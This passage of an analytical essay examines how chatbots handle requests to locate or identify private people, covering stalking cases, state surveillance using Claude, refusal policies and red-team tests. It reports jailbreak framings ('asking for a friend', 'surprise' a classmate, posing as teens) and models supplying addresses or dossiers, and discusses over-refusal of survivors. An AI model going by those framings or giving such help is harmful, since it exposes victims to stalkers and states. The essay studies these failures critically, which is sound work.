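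The file that reached the local police contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, so it is unclear whether the model calmed him, encouraged him or gave him practical help. The case also shows that a hosted chatbot can protect a victim by exposing a user's plans. Searching paper records or running a model on his own computer would not have alerted anyone.

Other offenders have used AI to create the material they harass people with. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes an Ohio man who had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims with threats and with real and AI-generated sexual images. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a US law against publishing intimate images without consent. Cole (2026) reports in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts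 Man Behind Bars* that he was sentenced to 15 years.

A Michigan man used AI to generate nude pictures of a social media influencer from her public photographs, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography*. The case shows that a model can be used to cause harm with public material. But it did not involve finding anyone, so a rule about searches would not have affected it.

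None of these five cases depends on a model having found the victim, but that is only weak evidence that models rarely do so. If a model had helped to locate the victim in one of every five stalking cases that involve AI, five cases chosen at random would still include no example about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These five were also not chosen at random. They became news because prosecutors or victims had chat logs or generated images to show.

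Prosecutors also have little reason to establish how a stalker found an address, because they can convict him for going there. The Illinois police used the word "researched", which could mean using a data broker, a chatbot or Facebook. A very large number of cases might contain such details. Dupré cites a victims' resource centre's estimate that about one in three women and one in six men experience stalking during their lives.

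### What the companies have documented

AI companies can see requests that never come up in court. Their reports include cases in which a model helped identify or locate people, but most of the users in those cases worked for governments.

Anthropic's report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one operation, a user aligned with the Chinese government, who spoke no Arabic, tracked Uyghurs in Syria. Software other than Claude copied messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then linked identities across platforms, picked out people with money troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang, helped locate specific individuals, and drafted messages in the local dialect to recruit them as informants. It refused several requests, including one about covert interrogation.

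This is strong evidence of uplift, since the model supplied both the language and the analysis. But it does not test the "already public" argument well, because messages in a monitored chat group are not public in the way a courthouse record is.

In a clearer example, an Iranian unit had Claude analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Anyone could have read posts like these, which put the people who wrote them at risk, but they were also protected because nobody could have read all the posts.

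A Chinese religious-affairs operation used Claude to write dossiers on targets from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. The dossiers included birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts. Anthropic says one operator did the work of a team of analysts. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on an office that replaced "many teams of analysts" and now produces thousands of investigations a month.

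Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) makes a similar point about misuse in general, saying that bad actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and do not gain new offensive abilities.

Practical obscurity is only the time and money it takes to compile information, so both statements are less reassuring than they sound. A security bureau with a dozen analysts has to concentrate on cardinals and exiled leaders. If a dossier takes almost no time or money, the bureau can add ordinary members of the congregation. It would still be targeting the same community, as Klein says, but it would reach people who used to be too unimportant to investigate. One of the people in the Chinese dossiers was an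 instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It is unclear how much this has already happened, because we don't know how many investigations the analysts used to produce and so can't tell whether thousands a month is an increase.

Klein also said that some users switched to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. Mali's government, which had used Claude to build a surveillance system, eventually ran the system on other models. For people with the technical skill to switch models, any one company's model therefore provides less uplift than AI as a whole.

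The reports cannot show how common such misuse is. Anthropic states that it selected the most notable and novel cases and does not consider them typical. A man who uploads one picture of a balcony would not stand out to the company's reviewers, because he would look much like a tourist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that people who misuse its models typically combine them with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes with other companies' models. A single company may therefore see only one step of a search.

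Outside governments, the clearest published example of AI helping to identify people remains the volunteers' campaign to unmask immigration officers.

### What newsrooms have gained

The evidence of benefit is also thin, though for a different reason. Surveys of journalists measure how often they use AI, not what they find with it. In *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* (2025), Neil Thurman and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 British journalists in late 2024. More than half used AI at work at least once a week. Transcription was the most common use, and only about a fifth used AI for story research in a typical month. Few of the journalists surveyed were investigators, and the models of 2024 were much worse than current ones at the tasks that matter here.

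Accounts of particular investigations are more informative. In December 2023 the *New York Times* trained an image-recognition tool to look for bomb craters in satellite pictures of southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. The tool flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters checked them by hand and identified 208 large enough to indicate 2,000-pound bombs. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute and City Bureau, two non-profit newsrooms, used machine learning to sort thousands of police misconduct files and found 54 complaints about how officers had handled missing-person cases.

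In both investigations, AI helped a small staff go through far more material than it could have read unaided, and people checked the results. The Iranian unit got the same increase in scale from Claude. Neither project used a chatbot, so they are indirect evidence of what today's models contribute. Both also used AI to find craters and complaints rather than the whereabouts of private people. The best-known attempt to name someone, the *New York Times* search for Bitcoin's creator, ended with a denial and no proof.

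OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a small example of the benefit. It describes a user linked to a Chinese influence operation against dissidents and critics around the world. OpenAI used open-source analysis to check the user's account of the operation's tactics and found matching activity online. The material was already public, but the people running the operation had also had some practical obscurity until someone looked for it.

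## Judging a user's purpose from the request

Combining public facts can expose a killer or a woman in hiding, so a developer wants its model to help the investigator and refuse the stalker. The model has to infer which one is asking, often from a single sentence and a photograph.

### The same words from opposite people

Suppose a woman who left a violent husband two years ago hears that he has moved. She asks a chatbot for his new address because she wants to know whether he is near her daughter's school and because a court officer has to serve him with a protective order. Her husband could send the same message about her, and he may even believe that he is the victim. Each would write that a former partner has threatened them, that they are frightened, and that they need to know where this person lives.

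Other legitimate and harmful requests are just as hard to tell apart. A father asks for help finding a daughter who has stopped answering his calls, and she may be missing or may have left home to get away from him. A woman who receives anonymous threats wants to know whether her former boyfriend runs the account, and a man wants to know whether his former girlfriend is posting under a pseudonym on a support forum. Both give the model the account's posts and some old messages from their ex, and ask if the same person wrote them.

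*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with software. Stalkerware, which secretly monitors another person's phone, has much the same functions as parental-control apps. The two differ mainly in what the user intends and whether the person being monitored has agreed. The models that Prakash and colleagues tested often recommended parental-control apps as if they were always legitimate, because app stores allow them.

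Some requests reveal more about the user's purpose than others. Few stalkers have any use for the location of a roadside execution, so the researcher's video of one is evidence that she isn't a stalker. The man's holiday photograph doesn't indicate why he wants the location.

### What a stated purpose is worth

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a chatbot for a private person's address and that one in ten means harm. That share is the base rate, the chance that a user means harm before the model knows anything else about them. Suppose also that 60% of the honest users and 20% of the harmful ones say they are journalists. (These are invented figures.)

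| Users | Honest | Harmful | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who asks | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Those who say they are journalists | 540 | 20 | 3.6% |
| Those who do not | 360 | 80 | 18.2% |

A user's claim to be a journalist lowers the chance that they mean harm to about 3.6%, because honest users make that claim three times as often as harmful ones. It also raises the estimated chance of harm for users who don't make it. The woman who needs her husband's address isn't a journalist, so unless she lies, she belongs to a group in which nearly one in five users mean harm.

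The statement stops being useful evidence once harmful users learn to copy it. If 60% of them also say they are journalists, the claim comes from 540 honest users and 60 harmful ones, and the chance that someone making it means harm is back at 10%. If harmful users prepare their stories more carefully than honest users, and 90% of them make the claim, it becomes a mild warning sign, since 90 of the 630 people making it (14%) mean harm.

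Anyone can copy another user's stated purpose. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European Union website, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate found that users could get round ChatGPT's safety features by saying they were asking for a friend or needed the information for a school presentation.

Real base rates are hard to find. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues used AI models to extract questions from a decade of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. Of 3,039 questions about the abusive use of technology, 242 (about 8%) seemed to come from people who wanted to abuse someone, which is close to the invented one in ten. Prakash and colleagues flagged 54 of their 193 questions (28%) as possibly coming from abusers, but they had chosen the questions to cover many kinds of abuse, so the 28% does not show how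 common questions from abusers are.

People may also ask a chatbot things that they would never post on a forum. Both teams had to judge users by what they wrote, as a model must. Two of Tabassum's colleagues agreed closely on which posters seemed abusive (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But they had whole posts to read, and nobody could check whether the posters were telling the truth, so a stalker who wrote convincingly about being stalked would count as a victim.

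### When to refuse

An estimate of the risk does not tell a model whether to answer. That also depends on how much good an answer does an honest user and how much damage it does when the user means harm. Let *p* be the chance that the user means harm, *B* the benefit of answering an honest user, and *H* the harm of answering a bad one, both compared with refusing. On average, an answer is worth

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*.

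This is negative, so the model should refuse, when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If the harm is fifty times the benefit, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The self-described journalists, at 3.6%, are still above it. Answering all 560 of them would produce 540*B* of benefit and 20 × 50*B* = 1,000*B* of harm. To lower the risk below the threshold, a user would have to say something that honest people say at least 5.6 times as often as harmful ones.

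The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the harm is 50 times the benefit, which is invented, like everything else in the example. If the harm were only 25 times the benefit, the threshold would rise to 3.8% and the model would answer the self-described journalists. Nobody can measure the ratio well enough to choose between 25 and 50, because the harm from disclosing an address ranges from an unwanted letter to a murder, and the benefit ranges from a returned wallet to a served protective order.

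The formula gives clearer results when the possible benefit and harm differ greatly. Naming a general who stands beside a mass grave may do a lot of good and little harm. If the benefit and harm are equal, the model should answer unless more than half of the users mean harm.

Data brokers reduce both the benefit and the harm of a chatbot's answer. If they reduce both in the same proportion, the threshold doesn't change, though the decision matters less. But if most honest users are experts and most harmful ones are novices, they reduce the benefit more than the harm, and the threshold falls.

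### One response for everyone who might ask

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, describing how the company wants them to think and behave. The constitution recommends that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message, and ask which response would be best overall. Claude usually can't check who is writing, and many people send it much the same message, so each choice amounts to a policy for all of them.

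This can lead to very different thresholds. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most of the people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefits are large. In the formula, refusing at one in a thousand implies that the harm is at least about 1,000 times the benefit, while answering when most users mean harm implies that the harm is smaller than the benefit.

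Who is likely to be sending a request depends on the setting. On a newsroom's internal system, nearly everyone who asks about a soldier's identity is a reporter, while anyone can write to a public app. Anthropic wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, but that principle does not determine whether Claude should help find someone's address, because the person at risk is not the user.

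The approach is hard on a rare user with an exceptionally good reason. Suppose that one of the 900 honest people is the woman with the violent husband, and that his address is worth 1,000*B* to her. Answering everyone would then bring 1,899*B* of benefit instead of 900*B*, but the harm would still be 5,000*B*, so the model would count her need in full and still refuse her. Telling the truth would not help her, because her husband can say the same things. The other 899 honest users also go without an answer, so in this example the model refuses nine honest people for every harmful one it stops.

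A defender of the approach could reply that the person at the address has also done nothing wrong and is not part of the conversation. Nobody can take back an address once the wrong person has it, but the woman can still go to a lawyer, a police officer or a victims' advocate who can check her story.

That reply assumes she can reach such people. Tabassum and colleagues note that many victims avoid formal help because they fear retaliation, stigma or disbelief. Prakash and colleagues knew of only three clinics in the United States that specialise in technology abuse. Refusals therefore do the most harm to people with few alternatives, who are also unlikely to have a press card or anything else a company could check.

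The objection is stronger against a flat refusal than against the approach itself, which allows partial answers. A chatbot could tell everyone how courts handle cases where the applicant doesn't know the respondent's address. That would give the woman some of what she needs without telling her husband anything about where she lives.

### Tests with suspicious requests

A model has to detect evidence of a bad purpose before it can estimate the chance of harm used in the formula. In December 2025 the technology news site Futurism tested this with questions about stalking. Dupré reports that when a user asked how he would stalk his ex if he were a stalker, Grok gave detailed, staged instructions that ended in physical violence. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts and encouraged the user to seek mental health care.

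Dupré points out that real stalkers are unlikely to call themselves stalkers, so Futurism also tried requests that left the word out. In one, the user said he wanted to "surprise" a girl he shared one class with, and Grok offered to help work out her movements. In another, the user said that a world-famous pop star was his girlfriend and had been ignoring him. Grok treated this as true and sent links to places where it said he might find her. When asked how to meet a professional athlete at his house, Grok said it couldn't help, then gave information about the house anyway. Other leading chatbots again resisted these prompts.

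The requests without the word "stalker" are better evidence, because several chatbots seemed to recognise a bad purpose that the user had not declared. But Futurism's report has no matching requests from honest users, such as a student planning a surprise party, so a chatbot that refused every question about where someone might be would also have passed the test.

CCDH and CNN ran a larger test in November and December 2025, on violent attacks rather than stalking. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and put 18 scenarios to ten chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Cueto reports in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* that the test produced 720 responses.

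In the conversations, the researchers included clues to the user's purpose, such as racist remarks or the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses.

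Some of the requests would have been ordinary in another conversation. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school to users who had shown an interest in school violence, but many new pupils and their parents want the same maps. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles. A chatbot can evidently respond to a clue with a warning and still answer the question.

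The test is strong evidence that these chatbots often failed to act on clues, but weaker evidence about whether they can tell good purposes from bad ones. Measuring that would require comparing their answers to the same questions with and without the clues.

The models are also a year old, though the problem remains. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in October 2026 three in five models failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorists' use of the internet.

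### Tests with both kinds of user

A chatbot can get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests by refusing everything, or on a test of only honest requests by answering everything. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, wrote 110 prompts, some as if from people trying to manipulate someone and some as if from people who might be victims. They wanted to catch two errors that the same model can make. One is over-refusal, which means declining a request it should have answered, such as a victim's question about a controlling partner. The other is helping a manipulator who presents his request as an ordinary one for relationship advice.

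Tan and colleagues added a filter to a small Llama model running on a local computer. The filter checked each answer for manipulative tactics before the user saw it and replaced risky answers with safer ones. Compared with a general instruction to be safe, the filter raised the refusal rate for manipulators by 33.6 percentage points and the rate of protective help for victims by 39.1 points. If the result holds up, a developer can make a model refuse more manipulators and help more victims at the same time.

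But the filter used an AI judge's scores to decide which answers to block, so it is not surprising that the same judge detected no harmful help in the answers that got through.

The prompts were also easier to tell apart than the two former partners' requests for an address. One manipulator asks for help keeping someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages, while a victim asks how to set limits with someone who keeps messaging them. The wording shows which side each user is on, so a model could pass without judging whether anyone was lying.

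Prakash and colleagues came closer to testing a false claim. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 that the user was a victim of intimate partner abuse, then asked questions that included the 54 suspicious ones, such as whether any spyware worked properly on recent iPhones. They also tested Ruth and Aimee, two chatbots made for survivors of abuse. All four could help perpetrators, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of the suspicious questions.

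The two-thirds figure may be based on very few answers, since the researchers checked 49 answers by hand from each of these chatbots and only six of the 49 were to suspicious questions. They also did not ask the same questions without the claim "I am a victim", so the study can't show whether the claim made the models more willing to help. It does show that a chatbot's intended audience offers little protection. Most people who visit a survivors' service are probably survivors, but abusers can use it too.

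### How well chatbots help survivors

When a model refuses an honest user, the user loses only what the answer would have been worth, and many answers to survivors are poor. Prakash and colleagues checked 268 answers to questions they did not consider suspicious and found that 86% fell short in accuracy, completeness or safety. The chatbots repeatedly suggested a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to people dealing with spyware or harassment, although it stops neither. They often failed to warn that removing an abuser's access could provoke him. In answers about doxxing, they often left out the advice to ask search engines to remove results.

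An imperfect answer can still be useful, and the experts set a high standard. But survivors may find it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. Prakash and colleagues surveyed 114 survivors and found no significant difference between their ratings of answers that experts considered perfect and their ratings of the other answers. The experts had considered only 22 answers perfect, so the survey could have missed a real difference.

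Tabassum and colleagues tested newer models in September 2025. They put 50 questions from victims to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and HopeChat, another chatbot for survivors. Of the 250 answers, 49 (19.6%) contained advice that could increase the danger or destroy evidence. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth, for example, suggested unblocking an abusive contact on Facebook to recover old messages, without mentioning the risk of renewed contact.

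A survivor may not find safer advice elsewhere if a chatbot refuses to answer. Tabassum and colleagues found damaging advice in 17.3% of the relevant web pages that Google returned for these questions, and in 13.3% of relevant Reddit discussions. These percentages are not strictly comparable with those for chatbots, because the researchers counted every chatbot answer, relevant or not. They do suggest that sending a user back to a search engine risks exposing them to damaging advice.

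Some chatbots also make wrong assumptions about users. HopeChat declined to answer questions about stalking and harassment that did not explicitly mention domestic violence. When a user asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude first suggested that feeling watched might be a sign of a mental health condition. Gemini assumed one user was a child, though nothing in the question indicated their age.

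These mistakes show how easily a model can make wrong assumptions about someone from a short question, even though they did not come from suspicion that the user was an abuser. HopeChat appeared to give fewer unsafe recommendations than it might have, partly because it avoided specifics. More than half of its answers contained no substantive technical guidance.

### Using earlier messages

A harmful task can consist of steps that each look harmless, so a model that judges every message separately may miss it.

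OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT to look for signs of possible harm throughout a conversation. OpenAI also trained a separate model to write "safety summaries", short factual notes about worrying things a user has said, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

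The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI does not mention requests to locate people, but the same method could apply to them. If the man with the holiday photograph had spent an evening writing about how his former partner would regret leaving him, the model could use a summary of what he wrote to recognize the risk when he uploaded the photograph of the balcony the next day.

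Context can also count in a user's favour. If a self-described journalist has spent a week discussing satellite images and witness statements, and honest users are five times as likely as harmful ones to have such a history, the chance of harm falls from 3.6% to about 0.7%, well below the 2% threshold. This calculation treats the history and the claim as independent evidence. Someone willing to lie about being a journalist may also be willing to fake a week of work, although that takes more effort than making the claim.

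OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations about harming others improved by 16%. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, they improved by 52% with GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how often the model still fails. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

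That last result is reassuring for most people but is weak evidence about survivors, whose conversations are not ordinary. A woman planning to leave a violent man and a man planning to attack his former partner may both write about threats, weapons, their anger and the other person's daily movements. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so some contained errors. If a summary confused who had threatened whom, ChatGPT could treat the woman with suspicion in later conversations too.

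Harmful users can also get rid of their history. Security Management reports that after OpenAI banned the person who later carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, she opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT. Even without a ban, the man with the photograph can discuss his former partner with one company's chatbot and send the picture of the balcony to another's.

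## Refusal rules and how chatbots apply them

If one company's chatbot won't tell the man where the balcony is, whether another will depends partly on its developer's rules. Some of these rules are usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Others are behaviour specifications, which describe how the model should answer. A company enforcing a usage policy can review weeks of a customer's messages before deciding what he was doing, while a model has to respond to each message as it arrives.

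### What the written rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a privacy rule that forbids them to supply private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Neither users nor companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch the rule off. What counts as private depends partly on context, and for public figures the model should give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

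OpenAI illustrates the rule with examples. If someone in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, but it should decline a follow-up request for her personal mobile number. If a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, it should list them with their contact details. OpenAI considers it an error to withhold the office number or the agents' details on privacy grounds.

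In another example, a user wants to approach the staff of a company called Acme about a business partnership. He asks for a list of all employees with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold the sensitive items, even if they have leaked online, and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI again marks a bare refusal as an error, along with an answer in which the model starts scraping LinkedIn for names and guessing email addresses.

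A different rule covers files the user already has. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make it, because rearranging information the user already holds adds very little risk. But the model may use only what is in the file. The photograph of the balcony does not show the hotel's name, so this exception probably does not cover the man's request. The privacy rule may not cover it either, since all its examples concern contact and financial details and he asks only about a place.

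OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That makes sense because anyone can claim to be a journalist. But OpenAI allows no exception for a good cause, so a real journalist cannot get around the privacy rule by explaining her purpose. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions of the specification, in December 2025 and August 2026, and neither summary mentions a change to the privacy rule.

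Anthropic's rules depend much more on what the user is trying to do. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to unmask or locate people from anonymous activity, or to compile dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". Someone who does the same things for another reason does not break that clause. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the policy's current version to 12 November 2026.

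A separate clause bars customers from tracking a person without consent by monitoring their location, movements, biometrics, online activity or associations. This includes analysing data already collected, and the clause explicitly covers facial recognition. Journalism is exempt unless it is done for one of the prohibited purposes. The same rules apply to agents, and the customer is responsible for whatever an agent does through a browser or other tools.

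OpenAI's rule on home addresses is stricter, as written, than Anthropic's. Anthropic bans collecting "non-public contact details" without permission, but an address that a data broker sells for a dollar is arguably public, so the ban may not cover it.

The journalism exemption may not cover the researcher with the war crimes video, because she works for a human rights organisation and is preparing evidence for a court. She would have to argue that she does not intend to harm anyone, which a soldier could dispute if her evidence helped to convict him.

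Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. Google's *We're updating our generative AI prohibited use policy* adds journalism to these reasons. These exceptions come closest to the test an editor would apply, but the policy sets out no procedure for requesting one.

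SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) governs Grok, the chatbot the company developed when it was called xAI. The policy bans "stalking, doxing, or phishing" without defining these terms. It also bans infringing a person's privacy, but its examples are about fake nudes, impersonation and defamatory pictures.

The newsletter Somantix Ledger reports in *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes* that Meta added six prohibitions from the European Union's AI Act to its global AI terms, and in *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* that it removed six, cutting the list from 14 to eight. Both sets included a ban on the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases. That ban restricts people who build face-search systems, but it doesn't address whether Meta's chatbot should answer a question about one woman.

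The table compares the other four companies' rules.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Public facts allowed, private contact details barred | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Locations | Home addresses barred; no example with a photograph | No tracking without consent; no locating anonymous people to harm them | No tracking without consent | Stalking barred |
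| Faces | No example in the privacy rule | Facial recognition barred | Biometrics need any consent the law requires | Nothing on identifying people |
| Journalism | No exception | Exempt, unless for a prohibited purpose | Exception possible | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's rule depends on the kind of information requested and whether the person it concerns is a public figure. A model can often judge both from the request alone, but the rule treats a stalker and a court officer the same way. Anthropic's rule against unmasking anonymous people depends on the user's purpose, which a request seldom reveals.

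### Police surveillance

Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent also restricts governments. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, drawing on Semafor's September 2025 reporting, reports that the ban frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE. Agencies were using Claude for national security work such as cybersecurity, but Anthropic would not allow domestic surveillance. OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow legal monitoring.

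An administration official complained that Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their work. The complaint has a serious argument behind it, since legislators and courts decide what the police may do and voters can replace the legislators, but a software supplier that adds its own limits answers to neither. Gizmodo replies that American police have conducted surveillance without warrants before and will almost certainly do so again, so a company has legal as well as moral reasons to keep out of it.

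Each company's test has a different flaw. A rule based on consent keeps a chatbot from helping a detective track a kidnapper as well as a protester, because suspects do not agree to surveillance. A rule based on legality permits whatever the law allows, and American law allows a great deal, including the sale of home addresses to strangers.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* said in 2025 that the law enforcement section had been reworded to make the existing position clearer, without changing what customers could do. The November 2026 text is blunter than the wording Gizmodo quoted. It names predictive policing and monitoring in law enforcement investigations, and bars customers from using Claude to suggest whom to investigate, charge or arrest.

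Anthropic's rules also let the company agree to different limits with "certain governmental customers" if it thinks the safeguards are adequate. Otherwise, neither ICE nor the volunteers who tried to unmask its officers may use Claude for facial recognition. Only a government agency, though, can ask for a contract with other terms. Governments carried out most of the surveillance that Anthropic has reported finding on its service, so how well the rules limit surveillance depends largely on which governments get such contracts and on what terms.

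### How chatbots answered

In December 2025 Futurism also gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 private people and asked for their addresses. Dupré, in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, reports that ten answers contained the person's current home address and seven an out-of-date one. Another four gave a correct work address. In a dozen cases Grok returned details of the wrong people, and it flatly refused only once. (These numbers add up to 34, so either one name counted twice or "a dozen" was approximate.)

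Fourteen of the 33 answers (42%) included where the right person currently lived or worked. If the names were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59%. Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses and lists of relatives that the user hadn't asked for.

Grok's wrong answers were also dangerous. It often listed several people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then prompted the user for more details to narrow the search. A request about one woman could expose half a dozen others, and a man who could not tell which address was hers might visit them all.

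xAI's terms already prohibited users from violating a person's privacy. But those terms applied to users and did nothing to make Grok refuse. According to Dupré, the company's documentation for the model described filters for certain classes of harmful request, and requests for personal information were not specifically listed among them.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similarly simple requests, citing privacy. Dupré does not say how many names Futurism tried on them, so the comparison shows a clear difference but not how large it is.

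In January 2026 Sherman ran a milder test, asking Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI whether they could provide someone's home address. All four refused. The refusals are weak evidence that the chatbots protect people, because Sherman hadn't named anybody, so even a chatbot with no refusal rule couldn't have given him an address.

Sherman's second question was where else he could find someone's address, and both Gemini and ChatGPT told him. Gemini described several kinds of public record and named people-search companies. ChatGPT at first gave only general categories, but named ten people-search companies when he asked.

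Sherman finds these answers troubling and thinks Gemini's was worse because it saved the user a step. But neither chatbot broke a rule like OpenAI's, which covers private information itself and not the existence of property records. ChatGPT's answer also mentioned courts, lawyers and professional process servers, which are what a woman needs if she has a protective order but no address to serve it at. An answer that left out the people-search companies would have helped her nearly as much and been less useful to a stalker.

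ChatGPT ended by offering to help determine whether Sherman's reason was "appropriate and legal". In its specification, OpenAI tells its models not to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to help. Either the model departed from that instruction or it was only inviting Sherman to explain himself. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the specification.

Refusal rules are designed for requests that users come up with, but in September 2026 Meta's AI suggested one itself. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a mother in Utah who posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her two young daughters. She had not named the child. When she returned to the video on Facebook, Meta AI was displaying a suggested question about who the young passenger was.

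She clicked on it, and the answer named both girls. The AI seemed to have combined her page with years of posts by relatives, including the girls' grandparents. It then suggested asking how old the girls were, and answered with a timeline built from birthday posts and birth announcements. OECD's *Meta AI Prompts Raise Privacy Concerns After Profiling Children from Social Media* (2026) adds that the answers revealed deleted photographs, but an AI system wrote that summary.

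The mother's screenshots are good evidence of what Meta AI showed her, but weaker evidence of what it would have shown a stranger, who might not have had access to the grandparents' posts. Either way, her caution did not prevent the disclosure. A rule about how to answer questions also applies too late when the product suggests the question to people who had not thought of it.

### What newer models answer

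Companies have since replaced the models that Futurism and Sherman tested. In the experiments described earlier, newer models answered other kinds of requests. Several gave coordinates for Bellingcat's unpublished photographs, and Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for more than half of the anonymous conference reviews it received.

These answers do not necessarily break the companies' rules. Anthropic forbids unmasking people to harm them, and the researchers did not intend harm. But they asked only a short question, and a stalker could ask the same one.

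Taken together, the tests suggest that chatbots' refusals are poorly targeted. Leading chatbots refused to give home addresses, which anyone in the United States can buy within minutes, but they worked out where photographs were taken and named anonymous writers, which most people could not do without help. The comparison is rough, because researchers tested different models with different prompts, and a chatbot may answer a benchmark question more readily than a request from a jealous former partner. One possible reason for the pattern is that a request for an address is more obviously an invasion of privacy than a question about where a photograph of a harbour was taken.

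### The case for refusing

A refusal protects people only if the model can recognise the request and the user cannot easily get the answer elsewhere. For the refusal to be worthwhile, honest users must also lose little.

A direct request for someone's home address is easy to recognise, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude showed. The model must still work out whether the name belongs to a mayor, an estate agent or neither, and Grok's wrong answers show that it sometimes confused people with similar names. Other requests are much harder to recognise. The man with the holiday photograph mentions no name, and many tourists must ask the same thing about their own pictures. Each step in linking accounts looks just as ordinary on its own.

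Refusal rules are also harder to apply to agents, which can find personal information the user never asked for. If a user asks for a briefing on someone he is about to meet, the agent might come across her home address while reading about her job. The agent must then decide, partway through a long task, whether to include the address, even though there is no new request to refuse. Anthropic holds customers responsible for what their agents do, which is reasonable for a business but will not stop a stalker.

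Whether the user can get the answer elsewhere depends on the task. Brokers sell addresses cheaply. Dupré argues that their databases are often crowded and hard to use, while Grok could check them against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records and present the result with confidence. This is a fair point about people with common names, since picking the right one from a long list takes work. But it doesn't make other chatbots' refusals effective, because in December 2025 a man whose request ChatGPT had refused could have gone to Grok, which refused one name out of 33.

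The same problem limits any refusal by a single company, because users can quickly switch to another chatbot if one will answer. If every popular chatbot refused, users would have to find another tool or do the work themselves, and some would give up. A capable user could still run a downloadable model such as Kimi K3 on hardware he controls.

Sherman also accuses AI companies of helping keep the brokers in business. The companies argue in lobbying and in court that they should be free to collect anything publicly available to train their models, and brokers depend on the same freedom. If he is right, a company may refuse to give out an address while defending the legal position that lets brokers sell it.

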